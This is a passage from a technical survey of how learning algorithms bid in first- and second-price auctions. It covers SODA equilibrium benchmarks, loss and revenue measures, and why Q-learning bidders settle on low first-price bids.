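Suppose the matrices converge, so that the expected profits converge too. If one bid earns more than another for the same value at the limit, each step eventually multiplies the ratio of the better bid's probability to the worse bid's by a factor above 1. If the step sizes add up to infinity, this ratio grows without bound and the probability of the worse bid goes to zero. Every bid that keeps a positive probability must therefore be a best bid for its value. This holds for every bidder, so each strategy is a best response to the others, and the limit is an equilibrium of the discretised game.

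For this result, Bichler and colleagues also require the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum. Their experiments often violate this condition, as do the display advertising computations, which use a step size of 10·t^(−0.05) at iteration *t*. The argument above holds without it because SODA calculates expected profits exactly instead of estimating them from noisy results.

The result applies only if the process converges, and in many games it does not. In matching pennies, for example, gradient methods cycle. Bichler and colleagues show that two standard conditions that would ensure convergence fail in their discretised auctions, yet SODA converged in every type of auction they tried. They also point out that a finite number of steps cannot confirm convergence, so in practice they stop when no bidder could improve its utility by more than about 0.01% by switching to a best response.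 This test is valid for any candidate profile, however the researcher found it.

An equilibrium of the grid is still not an equilibrium of the continuous auction. Bichler and colleagues prove that it is close to one for single-item auctions, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing. The guarantee is weak at practical grid sizes, because one step of the proof bounds a profit maximiser's loss from being confined to a 64-point grid at 0.071 per auction, when the equilibrium profit with three bidders is only 0.083. The theorem also assumes that utility depends on value minus payment, which excludes ROI. Comparison with exact formulas shows that the actual errors are much smaller than the bound.

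### Rebuilding the learned strategies

SODA's output and a learning program's record must be in the same form to be compared. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner run their programs for 10 million auctions and keep the last 50,000. For each bidder, they count how often each value occurred with each bid, then divide by 50,000 to get the same kind of matrix that SODA uses. With 21 values, each row is estimated from about 2,400 bids.

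This step discards the order of the bids. If two bidders take turns to win, the matrices show each of them bidding high half the time and low half the time, as if at random. If their strategies drift or cycle during the final 50,000 auctions, the matrices show an average that may not match their strategies at any point in the run. The matrices also don't show how one bidder would have reacted to a change by another, so tests for punishment need a separate experiment.

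### Four measures

Let uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) be bidder *i*'s expected utility when it plays its learned strategy sᵢ and its rivals play their learned strategies s₋ᵢ. Let bᵢ be its best response to s₋ᵢ, and let β be the equilibrium strategy.

- **Relative utility loss** is 1 − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)/uᵢ(bᵢ, s₋ᵢ). It keeps the rivals at their learned strategies and measures how much the bidder forgoes by not deviating.
- **Loss against equilibrium rivals** is 1 − uᵢ(sᵢ, β₋ᵢ)/uᵢ(βᵢ, β₋ᵢ). It puts the learned strategy up against rivals who all play the equilibrium.
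- **Bid distance**, also called L2 distance, is the square root of the average squared difference between the learned bid and the equilibrium bid, with values drawn from their distribution.
- **Revenue** is the average payment to the seller, which the researcher compares with revenue in equilibrium.

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* prints the ratio in the relative utility loss upside down, with the best response on top. A best response never earns less than the learned strategy, so the printed formula could never give a positive loss, but all the reported losses are positive. Bichler and colleagues describe the same measure as the relative improvement available from a best response, which would be the printed ratio minus 1. The two versions nearly agree for small losses but not for large ones. A loss of 2.4% on the definition used here is an improvement of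 2.5%, while a loss of 27% is an improvement of about 37%.

Only the relative utility loss can be calculated without first computing an equilibrium. It uses the learned strategies and the bidders' objective. If it is zero for every bidder, the learned profile is an equilibrium of the discretised game. The other measures depend on which equilibrium the researcher chose as the benchmark.

The loss against equilibrium rivals should never be negative, because no strategy can beat a best response. But Bichler and colleagues measured losses between −0.06 and −0.09 in a procurement auction with costs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, which suggests that their benchmark formula did not exactly fit the auction they simulated.

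Applied to SODA itself, these measures show how good the benchmark is. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner compared its first-price strategies on the 64-point grid with the exact formulas for evenly spread values:

| Bidders | Profit: loss against equilibrium rivals | Profit: bid distance | ROI: loss against equilibrium rivals | ROI: bid distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 1.4% | 0.013 |
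| 3 | 0.1% | 0.010 | 0.4% | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.023 | 0.2% | 0.014 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.084 | 0.5% | 0.070 |

The loss is largest for two ROI maximisers. They bid close to the reserve, where the return changes quickly from one grid point to the next.

Bid distance rises with the number of bidders even though the losses stay small. With ten bidders, somebody who values the item at 0.5 wins about once in 500 auctions, so almost any low bid is as good as another. In an extreme case, Bichler and colleagues had three bidders share one unknown value in a second-price auction, and one method ended 0.439 away from the equilibrium bids, on a scale from 0 to 1.5, with a loss that rounded to zero. A large bid distance therefore shows that the strategies differ but not that the difference matters to anyone. Bid distance is useful for catching errors that cancel out in revenue, such as one bidder bidding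 too much and another too little.

### An example with three profit maximisers

Three profit-maximising bidders compete in a first-price auction with no reserve price. Their values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids two thirds of its value. Suppose each has learned to bid *a* times its value, where *a* is at most 2/3.

The bidder with the highest value wins. That value averages 3/4, so revenue is 3*a*/4. A bidder with value *v* wins with probability v² and then earns (1 − *a*)*v*. Averaging (1 − *a*)v³ over all values gives each bidder an expected profit of (1 − *a*)/4.

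If two rivals both bid *a* times their values, a bid *b* of at most *a* wins with probability (*b*/*a*)², and a bid of *a* always wins because no rival bids more. For a bidder with value *v*, the expected profit (*b*/*a*)²(*v* − *b*) is highest at *b* = 2*v*/3. The best response is therefore to bid two thirds of the value, as in equilibrium, until that bid reaches *a*, and to bid *a* for all higher values.

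- For values up to 3*a*/2, the best response earns 4v³/(27a²), which contributes 3a²/16 to the average.
- For values above 3*a*/2, it earns *v* − *a*, which contributes 1/2 − *a* + 3a²/8.

The total is 1/2 − *a* + 9a²/16, and the relative utility loss is

1 − [(1 − *a*)/4] / [1/2 − *a* + 9a²/16].

At the equilibrium, *a* = 2/3, both profits are 1/12 and the loss is zero. At *a* = 1/3, where everyone bids half the equilibrium amount, revenue is 0.25 instead of 0.50. Each bidder earns 0.167, twice its equilibrium profit, but could earn 0.229 by deviating alone, so the loss is 27%. Most of the gain from deviating goes to bidders with fairly high values. A bidder with value 0.7 earns 0.229 on average by bidding 0.233, but could bid 0.333, win every time and earn 0.367. A bidder with value 1 has nothing to gain, because it already bids 0.333 and always wins.

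Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner use the same case to help readers interpret their results, and report a loss of 0.20 and revenue of 0.25. The coarse grid probably explains most of the difference. Rounding each bid to the nearest multiple of 0.05 and breaking ties at random gives a loss of 0.22 and revenue of 0.25. If nobody wins a tie, the same bids give a loss of 0.31.

If *a* = 0.6, which is 10% below equilibrium, revenue falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Each bidder earns 0.1 and could earn 0.1025 by deviating, so the loss from not deviating is only 2.4%.

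### Why a small loss can go with a large shortfall

Let δ be the proportion by which all three bidders undercut the equilibrium bid, so that *a* = (2/3)(1 − δ). Revenue then falls by exactly the proportion δ, while the relative utility loss is 3δ²/(1 + 2δ + 3δ²), or about 3δ² when δ is small. Halving a small δ therefore halves the seller's shortfall but cuts the bidders' loss to about a quarter. The bidders' loss shrinks faster because expected profit is flat near the best bid, so a small deviation loses a bidder very little, whereas the seller loses the full difference on every sale.

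The same calculation can be done for three ROI maximisers, whose equilibrium bid approaches half their value as the reserve approaches zero. In that limit, if everyone bids *a* times their value, each has an expected ROI of (1 − *a*)/(3*a*), and a best response earns 1/(2*a*) − 1 + 2*a*/3. The loss simplifies to δ²/(1 + δ + δ²), which is about a third of the loss for profit maximisers when δ is small.

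| Cut in all bids, and in revenue | Profit: relative utility loss | Profit: loss against equilibrium rivals | ROI: relative utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 11.1% | 15.6% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 50.0% | 14.3% |

If a researcher counted any profile with a loss below 1% as competitive, revenue could be up to 6% too low with these profit maximisers and up to 11% too low with these ROI maximisers. At a threshold of 5%, it could be up to 15% and 26% too low, respectively.

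For large bid cuts, the loss against equilibrium rivals is much higher than the relative utility loss. A bidder who halves its bid while the others play the equilibrium rarely wins, but if everyone halves their bids, each wins as often as before and pays less. The loss against equilibrium rivals therefore measures how much a bidder loses by bidding low alone. The relative utility loss measures the incentive to break away from a group that is bidding low together, so only it bears on whether low bids can last.

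The loss is also more sensitive when there are more bidders. When profit maximisers all bid 10% below equilibrium, the relative utility loss is 0.9% with two bidders, 2.4% with three and 19% with ten. The loss is least informative with two bidders, the case that most collusion experiments study.

A small loss shows that no bidder can gain much by deviating from the profile, but the bids may still be suppressed enough to cost the seller a lot. Revenue is the more sensitive measure of suppression, but only if the benchmark is right.

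### The benchmark has to match the objective

Suppose three bidders all bid half their value. If they maximise ROI and the reserve is negligible, these bids are the equilibrium. Revenue is 0.375, equal to the ROI benchmark, and the loss is zero.

A researcher who wrongly assumes that the same bidders maximise profit will compare 0.375 with 0.50 and find a shortfall of 25%. Calculating the loss will not reveal the mistake, because the researcher will use profit there too and get 11%, so both measures will indicate suppression where there is none. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake. If profit maximisers have learned to bid half their value, a researcher who believes that they maximise ROI will conclude that their bids are perfectly competitive.

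In a simulation, the researcher knows the bidders' objective and only has to use the right equilibrium formula. Nobody directly observes real bidders' objectives, and even complete records of their first-price bids and values would not be enough to identify the right formula.

### Reading revenue and loss together

The table assumes that the benchmark uses the bidders' actual objective, and the same grid and tie rule as the learning programs.

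| Revenue against benchmark | Relative utility loss | Likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close or higher | Small | Bidders play an approximate equilibrium | Bid distance, for errors that cancel out |
| Close or higher | Large | Failed learning or continuing exploration, without suppression | Loss with exploratory bids removed |
| Low | Large | Bid suppression that a bidder could profitably break | Whether rivals would punish a higher bid |
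| Low | Small | Mild suppression, or a different equilibrium | Size of the loss against the size of the shortfall |

People usually associate collusion with low revenue and a large loss together, but this pattern does not establish collusion. Bidders who keep their bids low because rivals would respond produce the same matrices as bidders who never learned that a higher bid would earn them more.

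High revenue with a large loss is easier to interpret. In an earlier version of their paper, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner found that ROI maximisers using Q-learning had a loss of 14% and generated first-price revenue of 0.406, compared with 0.344 in equilibrium. They attributed this to a failure to learn the best strategy. The programs were paying too much, which colluding buyers would try to avoid.

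When revenue is low and the loss is small, it helps to compare the measured loss with the loss that the revenue shortfall should have produced. If three profit maximisers generate 10% too little revenue because they all shade their bids too much, the loss should be around 2.4%. A measured loss of that size fits mild suppression. If the loss is practically zero, the bidders have probably reached a different equilibrium from the benchmark. The predicted loss is only a guide, because it assumes that all bidders cut their bids by the same proportion at every value.

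Researchers should report the loss for each bidder separately, as Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner do when different programs compete, because an average can hide one bidder who is far from its best response among others who are close to theirs.

### Exploration inflates the loss

Many learning programs never stop experimenting. Suppose one of three profit maximisers has learned the equilibrium perfectly but makes a random bid between 0 and 1 in 5% of auctions, while its rivals play the equilibrium. The equilibrium bid earns 0.083 on average, while a random bid loses 0.111 because the bidder overpays when a high one wins. Expected profit is therefore 0.95 × 0.083 − 0.05 × 0.111 = 0.074, which is 11.7% less than in equilibrium. With random bids in 1% of auctions, it is 2.3% less.

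These figures are close to the 13% and 2.7% that Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner measured for programs with the same exploration rates, so exploration accounts for most of the loss in both cases. If we ignored exploration, a 13% loss would suggest bids more than a quarter below equilibrium, according to the formula for three profit maximisers.

Revenue helps to distinguish exploration from bid suppression. Random high bids win at higher prices than equilibrium bids would, so exploration tends to raise revenue slightly, whereas suppression lowers it. A cleaner solution is to leave out exploratory bids when reconstructing the bidder's own strategy, or to let exploration fade before the final 50,000 auctions. If rivals are still exploring, their exploratory bids should stay in because they affect the best response.

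### The grid can change the equilibrium

With three ROI maximisers and a reserve of 0.05, the exact formula for continuous bids gives first-price revenue of 0.388. The equilibrium that SODA finds on a grid with steps of 0.05 gives 0.344, which is 11% less. If a researcher used the continuous formula as the benchmark, programs that had learned the grid equilibrium perfectly would seem to be suppressing their bids. The researcher could suspect the error from the loss, which would be zero here but should be about 1% if ROI maximisers had produced the 11% shortfall by uniform shading. The grid matters much less for profit maximisers, whose revenue is 0.496 on the grid and 0.500 from the formula.

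The problem becomes extreme with two ROI maximisers. As shown earlier, it is an equilibrium on the coarse grid for both to bid the reserve at every value. Revenue is then about 0.05, compared with 0.184 for continuous bids. The loss is correctly zero, but a researcher who compared revenue with the continuous benchmark would report that the bidders had cut revenue by nearly three quarters.

This equilibrium also depends on the tie rule. When a random draw settles ties, two bidders at the reserve share the wins at a very high return. If nobody won a tie, they would earn nothing when both were willing to bid, and either would do better by bidding 0.10. Computing the benchmark under one rule and running the programs under the other could produce a gap not caused by learning.

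An auction with a bid grid can also have several equilibria where the continuous auction has one. In their earlier version, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner consider two profit maximisers who both value the item at exactly 1 and bid in steps of 0.05 up to 0.95. If both bid 0.90 and split the wins, each earns 0.05 on average. A bidder who raises to 0.95 wins every time but still earns 0.05, so neither gains by changing their bid. Both bidding 0.95 is also an equilibrium, so revenue can be 0.90 or 0.95 with a loss of zero. With three bidders, each earns only 0.033 at 0.90 and would gain by raising to 0.95, so only the equilibrium at 0.95 remains.

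The tiny auction used above to illustrate SODA has a second equilibrium, in which a bidder with value 0.5 bids 0 instead of 0.25 and a bidder with value 1 still bids 0.5. Revenue is 0.375, which is 14% lower than the 0.4375 in the equilibrium that SODA reaches, even though both profiles have zero loss.

SODA returns one equilibrium and does not show whether there are others. Bichler and colleagues studied a procurement auction in which two suppliers can bid for a whole contract or for half of it. In one equilibrium, they compete for the whole contract. In others, each wins half at a high price, and neither gains by undercutting. SODA always found one of these high-price equilibria, and the one it found was the best for the bidders. A researcher who used it as the competitive benchmark would conclude that two suppliers who had settled on those high prices were competing normally.

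The continuous first-price auction has a unique equilibrium when bidders maximise profit and draw independent values from one distribution, so this problem does not arise there. On a coarse grid, or with other objectives, it is worth running SODA from several random starting points and calculating the learned profile's loss directly. Different results from different starts show there are several equilibria, but identical results do not prove there is only one.

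## Why did Q-learning bidders settle on low bids in first-price auctions?

The debate about learning bidders began with an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, in which two programs bid against each other for an item that both value at 1 in every auction. They can bid any multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, and a coin toss settles ties. In the second-price auction, the only equilibrium on this grid is for both to bid 0.95. In the first-price auction, as noted earlier, both bidding 0.95 and both bidding 0.90 are equilibria. The benchmark is therefore that competing bidders pay at least 0.90 under either payment rule.

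Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of one million auctions each. In second-price auctions, the bidders ended up bidding 0.95 every time. In first-price auctions, revenue averaged 0.24, and the final bids varied widely from run to run. The two programs finished on the same bid in every run, because a program that keeps losing earns nothing and eventually finds a higher bid that wins.

The theory of repeated games does not predict this gap. In one collusive scheme, both bidders bid 0.05 until one of them raises, and then both bid 0.95 forever. This threat works if bidders value profit in the next auction at least about half as much as profit in the current one. The exact thresholds are 0.49 under the first-price rule and 0.51 under the second-price rule. Taking turns to win is much easier to sustain in second-price auctions, because the bidder whose turn it is can bid 0.95 to deter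 the other and still pay only 0.05. The programs could not have carried out either scheme, since they kept no record of past auctions beyond a list of scores.

### How the programs learn

Q-learning keeps a score for each of the 19 bids. The score estimates the total profit from making that bid now and the best available bids afterwards, with later profits counting slightly less. After each auction, the program updates only the score of the bid it made:

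new Q(b) = (1 − α)·Q(b) + α·[r + γ·max Q]

Here r is the profit from the auction and max Q is the highest score on the list. The learning rate α (0.05) sets how far the score moves each time, and the discount factor γ (0.99) sets how much the future counts. This version has no "states", meaning it keeps a single list of scores regardless of what happened in earlier auctions.

With these settings, a bid that the program always makes ends up with a score of 100 times its average profit. Two programs that always bid 0.30 each win half the auctions, earn 0.35 per auction on average, and reach a score of 35. Two programs that always bid 0.95 reach a score of 2.5.

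In auction t, the program bids at random with probability 0.025·e^(−0.0002t) and otherwise makes the bid with the highest score. Over a run of a million auctions, each program makes only about 125 random bids, almost all of them in the first 50,000 auctions.

Most of the experimenting comes instead from optimistic starting scores. Every score begins at 100, although a program that won every auction at 0.05 could reach only 95. At first, any result therefore lowers the score of the bid that produced it. Winning at 0.05 lowers that bid's score to 99.9975, and losing lowers it to 99.95, so the program turns to a bid it has not tried yet. It keeps working through the grid until the scores have fallen to realistic levels.

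### Four candidate explanations

Banchio and Skrzypacz identified four differences between the auctions that might explain the gap, and designed simulations to test each one.

The main cause cannot be that first-price auctions, unlike second-price auctions, lack a strategy that is best whatever the rival does. The researchers simulated auctions in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids. No such strategy exists once the winner's own bid has any weight, yet the programs still always reached equilibrium when that weight was small. They reached it less and less often as the weight grew.

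Profitable deviations are also rarer in first-price auctions. If both programs bid 0.20, each earns 0.40 on average. Under the second-price rule, every higher bid wins at a price of 0.20 and earns 0.80. Under the first-price rule, only bids between 0.20 and 0.60 earn more than 0.40, so a random bid can easily miss them. But restricting random bids to the steps just above and below the current best bid, which removes most of this difference, hardly changed the results.

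The researchers also tested whether low bids are just as stable in second-price auctions but harder to reach. They started both programs with scores that favoured bidding 0.40 and gave them ten times as much random exploration as before. The second-price bidders went back to 0.95, while the first-price bidders kept bidding low, though not necessarily at 0.40.

The remaining explanation is that a first-price auction pushes the higher bid down when the two programs bid different amounts. The winner earns most by beating its rival by a single increment, so a program that wins by a wide margin has a reason to bid less. In a second-price auction, the winner's bid does not affect the price, so the winner has no such reason. To test the effect of a downward push, the researchers added one artificially by making the program choose, with some probability, the lowest bid whose score was close to the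 best. Bids then tended to end up below equilibrium in both auctions.

This last test is weaker than the others. It shows that a pull towards low bids is enough to suppress them, even in a second-price auction, but not that the one-increment incentive creates such a pull in an ordinary first-price auction. The case for the incentive explanation rests partly on the failure of the other three explanations.

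### How the bids come back down

Suppose both programs bid 0.30 and have a score of 35 for it. One of them tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65 instead of an average of 0.35. The score for 0.35 rises until it becomes the program's regular bid. The other program now loses every time, so its score for 0.30 falls until some other bid has a higher score. If it moves lower, it keeps losing. If it moves above 0.35, it wins every auction and the first program starts losing.

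If the rival also moves to 0.35, the two programs tie again, but each now earns 0.325 on average, and the score for 0.35 falls towards 32.5. The program that raised its bid first still has its old score of about 35 for 0.30, because it updates only the scores of bids it makes, so it goes back to 0.30. Its rival may follow, returning both to 0.30.

The payment rule matters most when a program bids far more than it needs to win. Suppose the item is worth 1 and a program bids 0.80 against a rival's 0.30. In a first-price auction, it earns 0.20 but could earn 0.65 by bidding 0.35. As it learns this, it lowers its bid, and the two programs are likely to meet at a low level. In a second-price auction, it earns 0.70 with either bid, so it can stay at 0.80, and the loser has to raise its bid to that level to compete.

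These movements explain why the programs do not settle permanently as long as they keep exploring. In a run of 100 million auctions with a constant 0.1% chance of a random bid, the first-price bidders moved between several low bids, while the second-price bidders spent most of their time at 0.95. Banchio and Skrzypacz, in *Market Design for AI Algorithms*, prefer this version of the experiment because continued exploration keeps temporary coordination from becoming permanent, and because real bidders would have good reason to keep exploring when markets change. If the bids stopped changing, they would have to be equilibrium bids, since Q-learning is good at finding the best response to a fixed rival.

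The same process explains why the average was 0.24 and not 0.05. While the programs were trying every bid, a bid of 0.05 almost never won and looked poor, whereas a bid of 0.50 won about half the time. When bids from −0.30 to 0 were added, which work like sitting out the auction, a bid of 0.05 won nearly 30% of the time against random rivals, and the programs settled on the lowest useful bids more often. A reserve price of 0.20 had a similar effect, because bidding below it also amounted to sitting out. The final bids looked much like the original distribution with the lowest part cut off.

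More competition raised first-price revenue but did not eliminate low bids. When the auction included an extra bid drawn at random between 0 and 1, the two Q-learning bidders mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, more than the 0.50 that would have maximised their joint profit. With a third Q-learning bidder, low bids were harder to sustain at a discount factor of 0.99 but returned at 0.999. The gap between the two payment rules remained when the bidders valued the item differently.

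### Would the low bids eventually disappear?

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that the low bids are long-lasting but temporary. They study a class of two-player games that includes first-price and second-price auctions between bidders with the same value, provided the bid grid is fine enough. If both bidders keep exploring at a constant but very small rate, they eventually spend almost all their time at the equilibrium, and the payment rule affects only how long this takes.

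The wait can be extremely long because of the term γ·max Q in the update. Suppose a program's best bid is 0.30, with a score of 35, and its score for 0.90 has dropped to 20. It now bids 0.90 at random and wins, earning 0.10. The update moves the score for 0.90 toward 0.10 + 0.99 × 35 = 34.75, so it rises to 20.7. The score rises despite the small profit because the target includes the estimated future profits from bidding 0.30.

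The equilibrium at 0.95 is secure only if the scores of all lower bids fall below 2.5, the score of 0.95 when both programs bid it. Rounds of outbidding push the scores down. A program that moves up to a bid with an inflated score earns less than the score implied, which lowers the score until the program gives the bid up. Random exploration of bad bids then pushes the scores back up. Xu and Zhao compare the result to a random walk that ends only when it reaches the equilibrium. In their pricing simulations, preventing one of the two programs from exploring unprofitable prices was enough to reach equilibrium in a reasonable time.

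Xu and Zhao therefore dispute the one-increment explanation. In auctions with a discount factor of 0.95, they varied how much the winner's own bid counted toward the price and measured how many random explorations the programs needed to reach equilibrium. When programs could explore only their best response, the number rose from one in the second-price auction to more than 10,000 in the first-price auction. When they could explore any bid, it rose far more steeply. Xu and Zhao conclude that exploring higher bids, rather than nearby ones, makes first-price bidding so slow to recover.

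Their evidence is better on why the low bids last, because they changed the exploration directly and measured the delay. But exploration of bad bids cannot be the only reason, since the first-price auction was thousands of times slower even without it. The winner's gain from lowering its bid remains a plausible reason for that. The theorem gives sellers little reassurance, because the programs in the original experiment made about 125 random bids each, and even 100 million auctions with constant exploration did not restore competition.

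### What happens when bidders see the lowest winning bid

When Google moved its display advertising auctions to the first-price rule in 2019, it also began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested how this information affects Q-learning bidders. Given the lowest winning bid, a program can calculate what each of its 19 possible bids would have earned and update all their scores after every auction, instead of only one. With this information, first-price bids came close to equilibrium across 500 runs, and the programs typically settled on a bid of 0.90.

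The feedback removes the outdated scores that drew the programs back down. Suppose both have raised their bids from 0.30 to 0.40. Without feedback, a program keeps the high score that 0.30 earned when the rival was also bidding 0.30. With feedback, it records zero profit for 0.30 after each auction, because that bid would now lose, so the score drops. It also records a profit of 0.55 for 0.45, which would have won every time, compared with the 0.30 it earns on average from tying at 0.40. Each program therefore has a reason to raise its bid until it reaches 0.90, where bidding one step higher would not increase its profit.

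Xu and Zhao prove a matching result for their class of games. If programs update all their scores at once, they can settle only at the equilibrium, even without random exploration, because a better response's score eventually overtakes the current bid's score without the program having to try that response.

The benefit depends on how bidders use the information. A program that records past bids could also use them to notice when a rival deviates and respond. Banchio and Skrzypacz cite simulations by Decarolis and colleagues in which bidders had such a memory, in a different type of auction, common in search advertising. In those simulations, more detailed information tended to raise the advertisers' rewards and reduce the seller's revenue.

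### Changing the settings

In a December 2024 preprint of *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner repeated the first-price experiment with 100 runs of 500,000 auctions each. They reproduced the low bids with the original settings, then varied the settings. The table shows the results when both bidders used the same settings.

| Starting scores | Discount factor | Random exploration | First-price bids |
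|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | Starts at 2.5% and fades | Low, as in the original |
| 100 | 0.25 | Starts at 2.5% and fades | Higher, closer to equilibrium |
| 100 | 0.99 | Constant 2.5% | Keep cycling and often return to low levels |
| 0 | 0.99 | Constant 2.5% | Reach equilibrium |

The effect of the discount factor fits Xu and Zhao's account. If the best bid earns 0.35 on average and the discount factor is 0.99, its score is 35, and the score of a bid that earns 0.10 drifts towards 34.75 as the program explores it. The two scores differ by less than 1%. With a discount factor of 0.25, the scores are 0.47 and 0.22, so the program can easily tell the good bid from the bad one.

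The last two rows differ only in their starting scores, so the optimistic start caused the low bids in that comparison. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner suggest that high scores make low bids more stable, and that a program can get stuck bidding low. They did not track the scores to test this conjecture. The result still complicates any general claim about Q-learning. Optimistic scores are a standard way to make sure a program tries every option, and Banchio and Skrzypacz chose them because they expected better convergence.

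Low bids also depended on the two programs being alike. Revenue increased when two Q-learning bidders used different settings and when there were more bidders.

### Other learning algorithms

Without states, Q-learning is a type of bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose rewards are unknown. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner also tested four other bandit algorithms, none of which adds expected future profits to a bid's score.

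- **Exp3**, described earlier, records each profit divided by the probability of the bid that earned it. It then multiplies that bid's weight, which sets how often it makes the bid, by e^(0.01 × the recorded result). A result of 3 therefore raises the weight by about 3%. In 1% of auctions it ignores the weights and picks any bid with equal probability.
- **Epsilon-greedy** makes the bid with the highest average profit so far in 95% of auctions and a random bid in the other 5%. Its average gives old and new results equal weight, whereas Q-learning gives recent ones more.
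- **UCB1** adds a bonus to each bid's average profit and makes the bid with the highest total. The bonus is 4·√(ln t / n), where t is the number of auctions so far and n is how often the program has made that bid. After 100,000 auctions, a bid made 1,000 times has a bonus of 0.43 and one made 10,000 times has 0.14. The program never bids at random.
- **Thompson sampling** keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution for the average profit of each bid, which narrows as results come in. Before each auction it draws one number from every distribution and makes the bid with the highest draw. Uncertain bids sometimes produce high draws, so the program continues to try them.

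Two Exp3 bidders reached equilibrium quickly. A Q-learning bidder bid much higher against Exp3 than against a copy of itself, and it took more auctions to reach equilibrium. Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling also reached equilibrium against themselves. Most mixed pairs did too, although UCB1 and epsilon-greedy produced lower revenue against some versions of Q-learning.

Of the four, only UCB1 bid low against itself, much as the original Q-learning program had. Its bids rose when it faced Exp3. UCB1 has no discount factor, so inflated expectations of future profit cannot explain its low bids.

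A better explanation may be that two copies of UCB1 tend to choose the same action at the same time. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) studied bandit algorithms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player always gains by competing but both are better off if they cooperate. The algorithms had no information about the game or about each other. Two copies of a deterministic algorithm such as UCB1 always ended up cooperating. Two epsilon-greedy algorithms with constant exploration never did so in the long run, and algorithms whose randomness fades over time did so in some cases.

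The same logic would apply to two bidders who always made the same bid at the same moment. Each would find that bidding 0.30 earns 0.35 on average and bidding 0.90 earns 0.05, but neither would ever see a bid of 0.35 beat a bid of 0.30. Low bids would look better because each bidder had tried them only against equally low bids. A rival that bids at random, as Exp3 does, breaks this pattern and lets the bidder learn what the higher bid would earn.

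The auction is less symmetric than the prisoner's dilemma, because a coin toss settles ties, which gives the two bidders different profits and pushes them out of sync. Douglas and colleagues found that a small amount of randomness in how UCB chooses between equally good options may not be enough to prevent the effect, but they did not study auctions. UCB1 was also still exploring heavily in the replication. If it had made all 19 bids equally often, each would still have had an exploration bonus of about 0.09 after 500,000 auctions, more than the gap between neighbouring bids. Some of its low revenue could therefore come from unfinished learning.

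The original result's relevance to real markets depends partly on how often similar programs bid against each other. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner think a mixture of algorithms is the most likely case in practice, and mixing usually restored competition in their simulations. Banchio and Skrzypacz raise the possibility that a single provider supplies its algorithm to many participants in the same market, which would make bidders more alike. Both experiments also fix each bidder's value at 1, whereas advertisers value each opportunity differently and their programs have to learn a bid for every value.

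## Do bidders with private values learn the equilibrium?

In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner also simulated bidders whose values vary from one auction to the next. These bidders came close to the equilibrium of the single auction, whether they maximised profit or ROI.

### The experiment

Three bidders compete in every auction. Each draws a value from the 21 multiples of 0.05 between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and picks a bid from the same grid. The reserve price is 0.05. Each bidder runs 21 copies of a learning algorithm, one for each value, and only the copy for the current value bids and learns. That copy receives its own reward, which is zero after a loss, but no information about the other bidders' values or bids.

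A run lasts 10 million auctions, so each copy has about 476,000 to learn from. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner ran each setting ten times with three algorithms: epsilon-greedy, Exp3 and Thompson sampling. They cut Exp3's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0005 for ROI maximisers, because the ROI from a single win can reach 19, while the profit is at most 0.95.

The table gives the first-price results when all three bidders use the same algorithm. Loss means relative utility loss, and the equilibrium row comes from SODA on the same grid.

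| | Profit: revenue | Profit: loss | ROI: revenue | ROI: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.496 | under 0.1% | 0.344 | under 0.1% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.509 | 13.2% | 0.355 | 11.6% |
| Exp3 | 0.497 | 2.7% | 0.350 | 2.6% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.495 | 0.3% | 0.349 | 6.7% |

Every revenue figure is within 4% of equilibrium, and only one is below it, by 0.2%. If the profit maximisers had bid half as much as in equilibrium, revenue would have been 0.25. Errors that cancel out could still leave average revenue close to equilibrium, but the bidders' strategies were close to the equilibrium strategy too.

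Second-price revenue was 0.496–0.497 for profit maximisers and 0.486–0.499 for ROI maximisers, compared with equilibrium values of 0.497 and 0.502, respectively. The payment rule therefore hardly affected the seller's revenue when bidders maximised profit. When they maximised ROI, the first-price auction brought in 28–29% less than the second-price auction, close to the 31% difference in equilibrium. The coarse grid exaggerates this gap, which is 22% in the continuous auction.

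When ROI maximisers learned with Exp3 or Thompson sampling, second-price revenue was about 3% below equilibrium. Small underbids barely reduce these bidders' ROI. Against two truthful rivals, bidding 10% below value lowers an ROI maximiser's expected ROI by about 1%, and a profit maximiser's expected profit by 2.8%. Most of the ROI comes from auctions won at low prices, and the underbid loses only those where the price would have been close to the bidder's value.

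### Large losses without low bids

Some of the losses in the table would look like evidence of collusion if they appeared alone. Epsilon-greedy's 13.2% loss is more than half the 20% that Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner report for bidders who halve their bids. But revenue with epsilon-greedy is above equilibrium, and its random bids explain most of the loss.

The second-price results support this explanation. A random bid loses 0.111 on average in a first-price auction but breaks even in a second-price auction, where the bidder pays only the highest rival bid. Epsilon-greedy bids at random in 5% of auctions, which should therefore reduce a profit maximiser's profit by about 12% under the first-price rule and 5% under the second-price rule. Epsilon-greedy's measured losses were 13.2% and 5.3%.

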